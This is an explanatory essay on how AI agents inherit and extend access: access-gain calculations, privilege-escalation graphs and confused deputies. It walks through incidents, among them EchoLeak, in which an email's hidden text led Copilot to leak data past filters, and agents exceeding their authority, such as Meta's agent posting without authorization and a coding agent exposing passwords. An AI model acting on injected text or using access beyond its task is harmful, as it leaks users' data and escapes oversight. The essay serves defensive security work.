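Narrowing an agent's task limits how much the text it reads can change what it does. If a clerk approves one invoice and the system fixes its number, amount and bank account in a transaction token, text that the agent reads later can't change those details. This helps only if the clerk has checked that the invoice is genuine. It also makes the agent less useful, since the company wanted it to handle invoices without a clerk approving each one.

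Attenuation also doesn't restrict what a sub-agent sends back. Ibrahim and Li give the example of a document containing an instruction to publish a company's code. The agent that reads it can't carry out the instruction because it has no access to the code. But it reports to a planning agent that can delegate such access to others, and a misleading report could lead the planner to do so. Similarly, a read-only invoice reader could give the invoice assistant a false bank account number, and the assistant could use its own authority to pay it. The company can prevent this particular fraud by having the payment program take account numbers only from its approved supplier records.

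## Working out everything a deployment can reach

No single list shows everything the invoice assistant can do. The mail system records the clerks' permissions, the finance database records the service account's, and the document store records the finance manager's. To find out what extra access a clerk gains through the assistant, somebody has to combine all three, add any further permissions they lead to, and subtract what the clerk already has.

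### Declared, granted, effective and used access

An assistant's "access" can mean four different things:

- Declared access is what the assistant's description says it is for. The finance manager described the assistant as a way to look up invoices and payments, and left out that its service account can also create payments.
- Granted access is what somebody has formally allowed. Some grants have no effect. Unit 42's test agent, for example, had scopes for Gmail but couldn't read anyone's mail.
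- Effective access is everything the assistant can in fact do, directly or through other systems, with all its grants combined. If the manager can open the redundancy committee's folder, so can the assistant, although nobody decided to give the assistant that folder.
- Used access is what the assistant has actually done. The logs might show that it opened 300 files last month, when the manager's credential could have opened 10,000.

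Microsoft calls an application overprivileged if it has a permission it doesn't use, or one that a narrower permission could replace. Its example of the first kind is a calendar application that can read and change files but has no features that involve files. The second kind is harder to find, because the application uses the permission and the logs look normal.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant whose effective access is much larger than the access it uses. A user asks it to summarise the open issues in one GitHub repository, which requires two read-only tools. But if the user connected the assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token, it has about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, and it can use them in every repository the user can access.

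### Combining the connections

Let P(x) be the set of action and resource pairs allowed to principal x. One such pair is (read, invoice 1042). A scope can also be written as a set, containing every pair it would allow. Each of the assistant's connections then contributes a set:

**delegated connection = P(user) ∩ scopes**

**app-only connection = P(service account)**

**stored personal credential = P(owner of the credential)**

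The deployment's effective access is the union of these sets. It depends on who is using the assistant, because the delegated connection does:

**effective access for a user = connection 1 ∪ connection 2 ∪ … ∪ connection n**

A person's access gain is whatever remains after subtracting the pairs that the person already has:

**access gain = effective access for that person − P(person)**

A delegated connection never adds to the gain, because it reaches only P(user) ∩ scopes, which is always part of P(user), so subtracting P(user) removes all of it. Any gain must come from a service account, somebody else's credential or another source that doesn't apply the user's own limits.

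*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to a single resource. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a requester who lacks it. The paper's condition for one is that the agent has permission to access the resource and the user doesn't. The access gain lists every pair that meets this condition.

The formulas need adjustment for real systems. If a tool exposes only part of what its credential allows, only that part belongs in the union. Microsoft notes that some data requires both a permission in its Graph API and a role in a separate system, so the connection provides only what both allow. Other connections provide more than the obvious list of permissions suggests. An agent's token in Entra combines direct grants with inherited ones, and an out-of-date search index can return text from files that the user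 is no longer allowed to open.

### The invoice assistant's access gain

Suppose the company has added a payment tool that uses the same service account as the database tool. The service account can read 50,000 invoices and create payments. A particular clerk may read 2,000 of those invoices and may not create payments. The finance manager's credential opens 10,000 files, of which the clerk may open 1,500. The clerk's gain is:

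**invoices: 50,000 − 2,000 = 48,000**

**files: 10,000 − 1,500 = 8,500**

**payments: the assistant can create them and the clerk can't, so the clerk gains this action**

**mail: (P(clerk) ∩ read-only mail scope) − P(clerk) = nothing**

Subtracting the totals works here only because the assistant can reach every invoice and file that the clerk can. If 500 of the clerk's 2,000 invoices were in an archive closed to the service account, the two would have only 1,500 invoices in common, and the gain would be 48,500.

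The company could make three repairs, one after another:

| Latest repair | Extra invoices | Extra files | Gains payment creation? | Extra mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 48,000 | 8,500 | Yes | None |
| The document tool uses each clerk's own credentials | 48,000 | 0 | Yes | None |
| The program checks every invoice query against the clerk's permissions | 0 | 0 | Yes | None |
| The company removes the payment tool | 0 | 0 | No | None |

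The file repair is the most reliable, because the assistant no longer has the manager's credential. After the invoice repair, the service account can still read all 50,000 invoices, so a fault in the program's check would restore access to all 48,000 extra invoices.

Removing the payment tool may not stop the assistant from creating payments, because the service account still has permission to create them. If the database tool accepts any query the model writes, the model may be able to create a payment through it. It would be safer to remove that permission from the service account, or to give the assistant a separate account without it.

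The gain also varies by person. The finance manager gains no files, while a temporary worker with no permissions in either system would gain all 50,000 invoices and all 10,000 files. A company that can't calculate the gain for everyone should start with the users who have the least access of their own.

A reviewer has to read the list of gains as well as count it, because the totals are a poor measure of danger. The ability to create payments is one entry beside 48,000 invoices, but it could easily do the most harm. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a permission, which "names an interface", from an effect, which "names a consequence". An effect includes the action and the resource, and can also include the recipients and the amount. Paying £40 to a regular supplier and £400,000 to a stranger may need the same permission, but the effects are very different. Parkinson and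 colleagues add that some dangers come from a combination, such as access to private data together with exposure to untrusted text and a way to send messages outside the company.

### Permissions that lead to other permissions

Some permissions let their holder obtain more. Hu and Khurshid (2023) reviewed more than 14,000 operations on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in *TAC*, a study they have since revised, and found five ways an account can do this. It can request additional permissions for itself, use another service to change who has them, or join a group that already has them. It can also change code that runs under another account, or create a new credential for that account. Reading a stored password has much the same result as creating a credential.

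The problem is much older than cloud services. *Privilege Graph*, a 1994 paper by Dacier and Deswarte, describes a beginner on a shared Unix computer who uses an expert's start-up file instead of writing one. The beginner's account runs whatever is in the file, so the expert can gain most of the beginner's privileges by editing it, even though no permission list records that access.

Suppose that, before any of the repairs, somebody lets the invoice assistant's document tool save files as well as search them. The assistant can now edit any file that the manager can edit, including a script that produces a nightly report. This opens a path to the payroll records:

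| Step | What the assistant can do | What this leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edit the script | The permissions of the reporting account, which runs the script every night |
| 2 | Read a stored password as the reporting account | The permissions of an administrator's account |
| 3 | Assign roles as the administrator | The payroll role, which can read 600 salary records |

A program can find such paths by treating the permissions as a graph. Each account or role is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can obtain the permissions of the second. The search starts with the assistant's direct permissions, follows every arrow they open, and adds the permissions it finds. Those may open further arrows, so it repeats the process:

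**R₀ = the assistant's direct permissions**

**Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ the permissions of every account or role that Rₙ gives control of**

The search stops when a round adds nothing new. It must stop because the number of accounts and roles is finite and the search never removes a permission. In the example, the first three rounds add the permissions of the reporting account, the administrator's account and the payroll role, and the fourth adds nothing. The 600 salary records are therefore part of the assistant's effective access, even though none of its direct permissions involves payroll.

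If there is no other route, removing any one of the three arrows closes the path. Giving the document tool each clerk's own credentials would remove the first arrow, unless clerks may edit the script. In that case a clerk could reach the salaries without the assistant, and the company has to fix a problem that predates it. To identify the access the assistant adds, a reviewer can run the same search from the clerk's own account and subtract everything it reaches from the original results.

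Hu and Khurshid base their worked example on the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. The attacker controlled a server whose role let it take on a second role that could read the stored data. A reviewer who listed only what the first role could read would have missed the server's access to that data.

### How well tools find these paths

The search can find a path only if its list of arrows includes every step. Hu and Khurshid drew up 219 templates, each describing how one type of AWS account or resource can obtain permissions from another. Their tool found the path in all 533 test configurations that contained a known path to a forbidden permission. Three existing tools missed between 12% and 26% of the paths in 500 invented configurations. They also missed both paths, each at least five steps long, in two configurations from real companies.

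The perfect score on the invented configurations is limited evidence, because a language model wrote them from AWS documentation and published accounts of attacks, and Hu and Khurshid had used much of the same material to identify the five ways of gaining permissions. The real configurations are better evidence, but there are only two. Each test involved a known path, so the results also don't show how many unknown paths the tool would miss. The tool is fast enough for regular use. It took less than 40 seconds on the larger real configuration, which had 251 accounts and other entities and 2,826 permissions.

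Hu and Khurshid built another version for companies that won't disclose their full settings to an outside reviewer. It queries one permission at a time, and the company may decline to answer. With a limit of 100 queries, it missed 27% of the paths in the invented configurations.

The templates cover only AWS, while the invoice assistant's path runs from a document store through a script to a payroll system. The search method would work just as well there, but somebody would first have to work out how access to one of those products leads to access to another.

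Other agents make the graph larger. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that an agent's reach should include the permissions of any agent it can influence. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel treats communication as two-way, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through its answer. To keep the graph manageable, the company leaves out connections whose potential impact falls below a threshold it sets.

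These arrows are weaker than the ones in the payroll example because an agent may ignore what it reads, whereas the reporting account will certainly run the edited script. Parisel therefore describes the result as exposure and doesn't claim that every path lets one agent control another. A company could run the search with and without the influence arrows to see which results depend on them.

### Why no tool can answer the question in general

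A reviewer would like to know whether any sequence of future actions could give a clerk the right to create payments. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't contain it before.

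The proof shows that such commands can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer with unlimited memory. Each subject represents one cell of the machine's memory, and the commands create more subjects as the machine needs more space. Harrison and colleagues arranged the commands so that a particular right leaks only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will reach that state, so no algorithm can determine in every case whether a right will leak.

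If nobody can create new subjects or objects, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it would probably take impractically long in the worst cases. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result still holds. They also proved that the result applies to the narrower question of whether a particular subject can gain a particular right to a particular object, which is what the reviewer wants to know about the clerk.

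Harrison and colleagues stressed that the result doesn't rule out answers in individual cases or for restricted types of system. According to *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder that same year presented a system for which an algorithm can answer the question in time proportional to the system's size.

This became the take-grant model, which represents subjects and objects as a graph and has only four rules, as Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains:

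- Take: a subject with the "take" right over something can acquire any right that it has.
- Grant: a subject with the "grant" right over something can give it any of the subject's own rights.
- Create: a subject can create a new subject or object and have any rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights it has over something.

Under these rules, whether one party can obtain a right depends mainly on whether a suitable chain of "take" and "grant" arrows connects it to a party that has the right. An algorithm can check this quickly, even though subjects can create new subjects without limit. But the model is too simple for most companies. Dacier and Deswarte point out that it can't restrict which rights a subject grants. For example, it couldn't express a rule that the invoice assistant may pass on the right to read invoices but not the right to pay them.

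### What real tools calculate

Practical tools avoid the problem by analysing a snapshot of the accounts, roles and permissions that exist at one moment. They apply a fixed list of ways to gain more permissions until they find nothing new. This search only adds permissions, so it doesn't have to try the steps in every possible order. The simplification can produce false alarms. For example, a basic search may report that the assistant can both create and approve a payment, even if the company forbids one account to do both.

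A snapshot also goes out of date. The search may find no path to payroll on Monday, and on Tuesday somebody may store a new password where the reporting account can read it. Hu and Khurshid suggest running their tool on every change to a company's permissions before it takes effect. This answers a more modest question, whether the right a user is about to give away could spread to people who shouldn't have it. Harrison and colleagues considered this the least a user should be able to ask.

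They also recommended leaving trusted people out of the analysis. An administrator who may grant anything to anyone makes every right reachable, so a tool that counts the administrator's voluntary decisions will report that everything is unsafe. For the invoice assistant, the reviewer can assume that administrators won't deliberately give a clerk payroll access. But the administrators' accounts have to stay in the graph, because the assistant might gain control of one through a stored password.

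### Reach and risk

Security teams may object that these searches exaggerate the danger, since nobody will ever follow most of the paths. The objection has some support, as Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. A team that treats every reachable file as an emergency will also waste time on paths that are very hard to use.

Reach measures how much harm is possible, and the company has to estimate separately how likely that harm is. If the search for everything the assistant can reach is complete, a mistake or an attack through the assistant can't affect anything the search didn't find, however the model behaves. This fails if the reviewer overlooks a connection, so leaving out a forgotten API key is a more serious flaw in the analysis than including a few unlikely paths.

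An agent's past actions are a poor guide to how likely it is to use the rest of its access. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. The invoice assistant may never have created a payment, but that doesn't make it unlikely to create one after reading a fraudulent email.

Dacier and Deswarte proposed weighting each arrow in the graph by how likely someone is to succeed in using it. An easily guessed password, for example, would count as a more likely route than a carefully chosen one. Snyder's work suggests another measure, the smallest number of subjects who would have to take part. A path the assistant can complete alone deserves more attention than one that also needs two employees to cooperate.

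The steps on the path to payroll aren't independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities could understate the risk. If each of the three steps had a 10% chance of success, multiplying would give 0.1% for the whole path. But an attacker who got the assistant to change the script could include the other two steps in it, so the true figure might be close to 10%. The company can act on this path without a precise estimate by moving the script to a folder that the manager's credential can't edit.

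## Why inherited access lets people do more than they are allowed

A program can let people do things they aren't permitted to do even if its code has no bugs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this happened in about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on the language features customers used and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

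Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have done differently. It couldn't reject every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It couldn't reject every file in its own directory either, because some people had legitimate access to files there. A list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry whenever somebody added a sensitive file. The code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it and "became wrong" only when the company gave the compiler the extra permission.

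Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two. If the compiler had selected the customer's authority, it would have failed to open the billing file. But some programs needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that needed protection.

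Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a resource and give permission to use it. The customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer with no right to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to hand over. The invoice assistant could come closest to this by using a token limited to a clerk's invoices when it answers that clerk's questions, and using the service account only for tasks the company has chosen itself.

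Siu and colleagues write their condition for a confused deputy in terms of R, the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. It applies when the agent accesses a resource for a user and:

**(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R**

In one example, an employee who has no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salaries, and the agent does so with its own administrative access.

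Taken literally, this condition also covers harmless cases. Tymshare intended its compiler to write to the statistics file whenever a customer ran it, even though customers couldn't write to that file directly. This differs from the billing file case because Tymshare's programmers, not the customer, chose the file. A reviewer who finds a permission in a clerk's access gain should therefore also ask how much control the clerk has over its use. The invoice assistant can safely record each question in a log that clerks can't edit, as long as a clerk can't choose where it writes.

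### How text turns permissions into effects

Tymshare's customer could control only a file name. A person who writes text for an agent to process may influence which tools it uses and what it does with them. The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has permissions that some people lack.
2. It selects which permissions to use, and how, by processing text.
3. Some of the people who lack the permissions can influence that text.
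4. The system that holds the resource checks the agent's credential and not where the request came from.
5. Those people can therefore cause effects that they have no permission to cause.

This is possible but not certain, since a model may ignore the text. Anyone who wants to steal information also needs a way to receive it. A clerk can read the answer on the screen, but a supplier needs the assistant to send the information out of the company. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, Willison blames a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot on the combination that Parkinson and colleagues warn about: private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, although an outsider could still cause damage that doesn't depend on receiving data, such as a false payment.

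Companies can weaken each premise, but usually only for some people or some tasks. With delegated access, the assistant has no permissions the clerk lacks, so the clerk gains no extra access by using it. But the assistant is allowed to read the clerk's mailbox and a supplier is not, so delegated access does not stop a supplier from gaining access to the mailbox through the assistant.

Fixing the plan in advance reduces how much text can influence which tools the assistant uses. Suppose a clerk asks whether the company has paid an invoice. Before the model reads anything from the supplier, the program could set three steps: fetch the invoice, look up its number in the finance database and report the result. Hidden text in the invoice might make the answer wrong, but it couldn't add a payment to the plan. A fixed plan suits routine questions better than open ones, such as why a supplier is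 complaining, where the assistant needs the first result to decide what to look for next.

The Tymshare compiler also shows that a fixed plan isn't enough. Its steps were all fixed in code, but a customer still destroyed the billing records by supplying one argument. If an invoice assistant follows a fixed plan for payments but copies the bank account number from the invoice, the supplier still controls where the money goes.

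Filters are meant to stop harmful text from reaching the model, but a filter that examines only the text will block some useful instructions or miss some harmful ones. Siu and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a recipe website. A user who asks an agent to follow a recipe wants it to obey the website's instruction to bake at 350°F, but not an instruction to email the user's data to a stranger. Both come from an outsider, and only the user's task distinguishes them.

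A company can keep outsiders' text away from the model altogether, which is more reliable than filtering it. But much of the invoice assistant's job is reading what suppliers send, and the company can't exclude the clerks' own questions.

The last premise weakens if each request carries the identities of the clerk and every agent involved. The finance database could then refuse a query that the clerk isn't allowed to make. But this record of delegation doesn't include the supplier, who delegated nothing. If the supplier's email caused the query, the database would still receive a valid request from the assistant on behalf of the clerk.

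Surapani and colleagues therefore distinguish a graph of who passed authority to whom from a graph of where information came from. They argue that an authorization decision should use both, and they describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. The information graph is hard to construct. Siu and colleagues' framework relies on a function that identifies which pieces of text led the model to take an action, and they present it as an ideal that real systems can only approximate. A program can record every document that entered the model's input, but that doesn't establish which one the model followed.

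### When a user borrows the agent's access

In the simplest form of escalation, an employee makes a request and the agent carries it out with permissions that the employee doesn't have.

Cross (2026) reports in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* that, in a 2025 test, the security team at ServiceNow, a workplace software company, got one of the company's own agents to change employees' salaries. The agent was built for routine personnel requests. An employee asking about holiday entitlement has no right to change anyone's pay, but the agent had a tool function that could write to the salary database. The developers didn't intend the agent to use that function for such requests, but nothing outside the model prevented it from doing so.

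An employee would not have needed a stolen password or access to the salary database to mislead the agent in the same way. The testers were trying to mislead it, so the case doesn't show how often an ordinary employee would do so by accident. Cross recommends giving such an agent read-only access to leave balances and limiting each tool to approved functions, but doesn't report what ServiceNow changed in the agent it tested.

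Some security companies believe this kind of escalation is common. Michael Bargury, a founder of Zenity, told Fortune that the company had seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who shouldn't have had it. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, quotes Bargury but doesn't say how many cases there were or whose permissions the agents used. Zenity sells products for monitoring agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

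Some of Zenity's cases may have a different cause. As John explains, Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to view, which can include sites shared with the whole company and groups that nobody has reviewed for years. An employee who finds a redundancy plan this way has gained no access, because they could have opened the file without Copilot, and the company has to correct the file's permissions. If the employee couldn't have opened the file directly, the agent is using somebody else's access or an out-of-date copy, and the company has to correct the agent's connection.

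### When outside text borrows the user's access

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who has no account at the victim's company and can't use its Copilot. The attacker can only email an employee. Copilot can read that employee's mail and every file the employee may open.

After the email arrives, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's documents, and the email's text leads it to put confidential information into a web address in its answer. The employee's application loads that address automatically, which sends the information to the attacker. The employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything.

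Microsoft had several defences against this. A filter was meant to detect emails that contained instructions for Copilot, but it missed the attacker's email, which looked like a normal request to a colleague. Another program removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The application also loaded content only from approved websites, so the researchers sent the request through an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from other addresses. This made the Teams service a second confused deputy, because it used its own approval for a request from someone who had none.

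The permission checks on the company's files all worked correctly. The employee was allowed to read everything Copilot retrieved, and Copilot was allowed to read it on the employee's behalf. Delegated access limited the possible loss to what one employee could read, which may still be a lot.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Customers didn't have to do anything, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. Microsoft's later changes reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some situations, which addresses the cause more directly than a better filter.

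A similar flaw affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when users connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an email could lead the agent to search the user's inbox and send private information to an attacker's website. The request would come from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and their company's monitoring might not record it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

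Such fixes close a particular route without changing what the agent can read. In June 2026, researchers demonstrated another way to make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a user's data, this time by having the user click a link containing the attacker's text. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Copilot might then search for information the user was authorized to read and include it in an outgoing request. Microsoft fixed this flaw on its servers too, and there were no reports of real attacks. ThaiCERT still advised administrators to review their users' permissions, which would limit the damage from any similar flaw.

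### When a thief takes an integration's token

An attacker who has an agent's token doesn't need to influence the agent. Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for the services that customers had connected to it, including Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records.

In August 2025, somebody stole the tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thief used them from 8 August, or earlier, until at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Google researchers told The Hacker News (2025) they knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. Salesloft later said the attacker had obtained the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. When CyberScoop reported this, Salesloft hadn't explained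 how the attacker got in or why the tokens were there.

Salesforce received valid tokens and allowed what they permitted, so the thief did not need to exploit a flaw in it. Drift's model was not involved, so a filter on its input or a fixed plan for its tools would not have helped. A stolen blueprint credential would be dangerous for the same reason, since it works for every agent made from the blueprint.

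The access that customers had granted Drift determined what the thief could reach. Some customers had connected Drift to their email, and on 9 August the thief used the tokens from those connections to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues explain that the thief couldn't have opened other accounts at the same companies, because nobody had connected them to Drift. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but that the email connection had exposed one account.

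But the thief searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which could open more paths like the invoice assistant's path to payroll. Revoking Drift's tokens wouldn't disable those passwords and keys, so Larsen and colleagues told affected companies to find and replace them.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace while the investigation continued. Google later revoked the tokens for the email connection and disabled Drift's integration with Google Workspace.

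Because the three kinds of escalation depend on different weaknesses, a remedy for one may do nothing about another:

| Remedy | A user borrows the agent's access | Outside text borrows the user's access | A thief uses a stolen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to the user's permissions | Prevents it | Limits the loss to what the user can reach | Limits the loss in the same way |
| Narrow the scopes | Reduces what the user gains | Reduces what the outsider gains | Reduces what the thief gains |
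| Filter the model's input | Helps little, since the agent has to accept users' requests | Stops some attempts | No effect |
| Tie the token to the program that holds it | No effect | No effect | Helps unless the thief also controls that program or has its key |
| Require a person's approval | Helps if the approver has the authority the user lacks | Helps if the approver can see the harmful action | No effect if the thief can bypass the approval step |

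Limiting the agent to the user's permissions and narrowing its scopes both help in all three cases. Narrowing the scopes takes more work because someone must first work out which permissions the agent needs.

### Do agents only inherit old risks?

Some companies argue that agents create no new risk because the harm comes from permissions that were already too broad. Amazon made this argument publicly in February 2026, after the Financial Times reported that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was responsible for a December 2025 interruption to one of the company's cloud services. Amazon blamed "a misconfigured role" and said the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual changes.

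According to The Stack, Amazon said an engineer had been using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that the December interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". The employee also described a second outage, which Amazon says never happened. The two explanations of the December interruption are compatible, since the role may have been too broad and the engineers may also have relied too much on the agent.

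Much of Amazon's argument is true. Tymshare's compiler involved no language model, and the Drift thief didn't need one. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the individual security principles in their review is new. Connecting an agent to an old service account doesn't change what that account can do, and narrowing the account's permissions would reduce the danger from agents, ordinary programs and people.

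But an agent can give people access they didn't have. Connecting the finance manager's account to the invoice assistant let thirty more people use the manager's permissions, even though the permissions themselves didn't change.

An agent also makes it easier to cause harm with existing permissions. Before EchoLeak, an outsider could already send an employee an email, and the employee could already open confidential files. But the wording of an email could make Copilot search those files, which wouldn't happen in a mail program that only displays the email. Bargury makes a related point about employees, who might need many hours to find a sensitive file they already had access to. In Bargury's view, companies relied on this effort to deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

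Safeguards that work for people may not work for agents. According to Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, which summarises the Financial Times report, significant changes normally needed approval from several people. The agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's permissions, which were broad enough to let it act without that approval. An engineer with the same permissions could also have skipped the approval, but might have asked for it anyway out of habit or caution.

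It is harder to say how much more often agents cause harm. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, but Cyera sells security products, and a count can't show whether people with the same permissions would have done less damage. The better reason for concern is that agents make old permissions available to more people and use them faster, so access that a company tolerated for years may no longer be acceptable once an agent has it.

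### Permitted actions that don't serve the task

Even if the company removes all the extra access the clerks gain through the assistant, the assistant can still misuse the clerks' own permissions, because permissions determine which actions are possible, not whether an action makes sense.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that was doing a routine code review. When it couldn't find its configuration file, it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are program settings that often include credentials. It then exposed working passwords. Some programming tasks may require permission to read those variables, but this review didn't require their contents to appear anywhere.

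Siu and colleagues propose checking whether each action serves the user's task, in addition to checking permissions. In one of their examples, a user asks a cooking assistant to suggest recipes, and the assistant switches on the microphone to record the conversation in the room. The assistant may have permission to use the microphone, and the conversation might mention ingredients, but a request for recipes doesn't justify recording it.

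In other cases, even a formal definition of misuse can give an unclear answer about an ordinary transaction. Suppose the user asks the assistant to buy ingredients, and the recipe website contains an instruction to use a particular one of the user's payment cards. Siu and colleagues consider this purchase a violation because the website chose the card. But the test for instruction sources in their combined formula would allow it, since that test accepts an outsider's instruction whenever the resulting action serves the task, as this purchase does. Their separate test of where information may flow might still prevent the purchase.

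The researchers suggest that, in practice, a language model could judge whether an action serves the task. Such a judge may catch the microphone recording, but like the agent, it would make decisions from text that outsiders may have influenced, because it would have to process information about what the agent had read and done. It can be worthwhile as an extra check, as long as the company doesn't broaden the agent's permissions because of it.

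Narrower permissions have a predictable effect, although they can't identify misuse. No text can make the invoice assistant create a payment if it lacks permission to do so. If its job includes payments, the company has to decide which ones to allow without further checks, and it may want a person to help check the rest.

### Asking a person to approve

The program around an agent can hold an action until a person approves it. Cross reports that ServiceNow's chief technology officer, Pat Casey, opposes full automation of high-stakes work. An agent could instead draft a payment or a salary change and queue it for review. However, Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and that only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

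Who should approve a payment depends on where the danger comes from. If a clerk asks the invoice assistant for a payment that the clerk has no right to make, the approver has to be someone with authority over that payment, because the clerk's own approval would only repeat the request. When the danger comes from a supplier's email, the clerk may be a suitable approver, since the clerk didn't write the email and may notice that the payment is wrong.

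The approver also needs to see what the program will do. An invoice that misleads the model into making a payment could also mislead it into describing the payment as routine. The program should therefore display the amount, recipient and bank account from the request it is about to send, not the model's summary of them. Even an approval step like this wouldn't have helped with EchoLeak. A step for approving emails or payments would never have appeared, because the employee had only asked a question and the leak happened when the application displayed the answer.

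People can also approve too much. If each of the thirty clerks caused 40 tool calls a day and every call needed approval, somebody would have to review 1,200 calls a day, which would take ten hours at 30 seconds each. If one call in 10,000 were harmful, the approver would see about eight days of harmless requests for every harmful one, and would probably have stopped reading closely by then. South warned against asking users about every permission because of this approval fatigue.

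Few studies seem to have directly measured approval fatigue among people who supervise agents, so nobody can say with much confidence how many requests are too many. The problem does get worse as agents become faster and more numerous, because people have more requests to review. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine failures including oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Burleigh (2026), in *Top ServiceNow exec on clients delivering ‘life-changing’ results with AI agents*, reports that ServiceNow's Paul Fipps said some of the company's clients "can't rely on humans" to keep agents in check. ServiceNow has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software for supervising agents, but the growing number of requests supports it.

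A person who has time to think may still trust the agent too much. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes how, in March 2026, an engineer used an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on an internal forum without authorization, and another employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, employees could reach sensitive company and user data that they weren't authorized to see. Meta said nobody had misused user data. The agent didn't need permission to change the systems, because a person with that permission made the change for it.

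Approval works best when it is rare and the approver can check what they are approving. The company could let the invoice assistant read invoices without approval, pay regular suppliers up to a small limit, and ask a manager only about larger payments or new bank accounts. If this produced a dozen requests a day, the manager could compare each account number with the supplier's records or call the supplier.

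The permission system also has to enforce the approval, because telling the model to wait for the manager wouldn't be enough. After the December interruption, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems its customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. For the invoice assistant, the safest arrangement is a service account that can draft payments but not release them, and a payment system that accepts releases only from a manager's own account.

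## What to write down about each deployment's access

Before the company can stop the invoice assistant from creating payments, someone has to find out which account lets it do so and what else depends on that account. The finance manager who built the assistant may have forgotten or left. The company can keep this information in an access record, a document it keeps up to date listing what a deployment can reach, on whose authority, why, and until when.

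Many companies already have documents that overlap with an access record. An asset inventory lists the assistant, usually with its owner and location but not its permissions. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. It can't cover access, because the same model may run in hundreds of deployments with different access. A policy sets rules, such as a ban on assistants using personal credentials. The access record describes the access each deployment actually has, including that of the invoice assistant's document tool, which breaks this rule.

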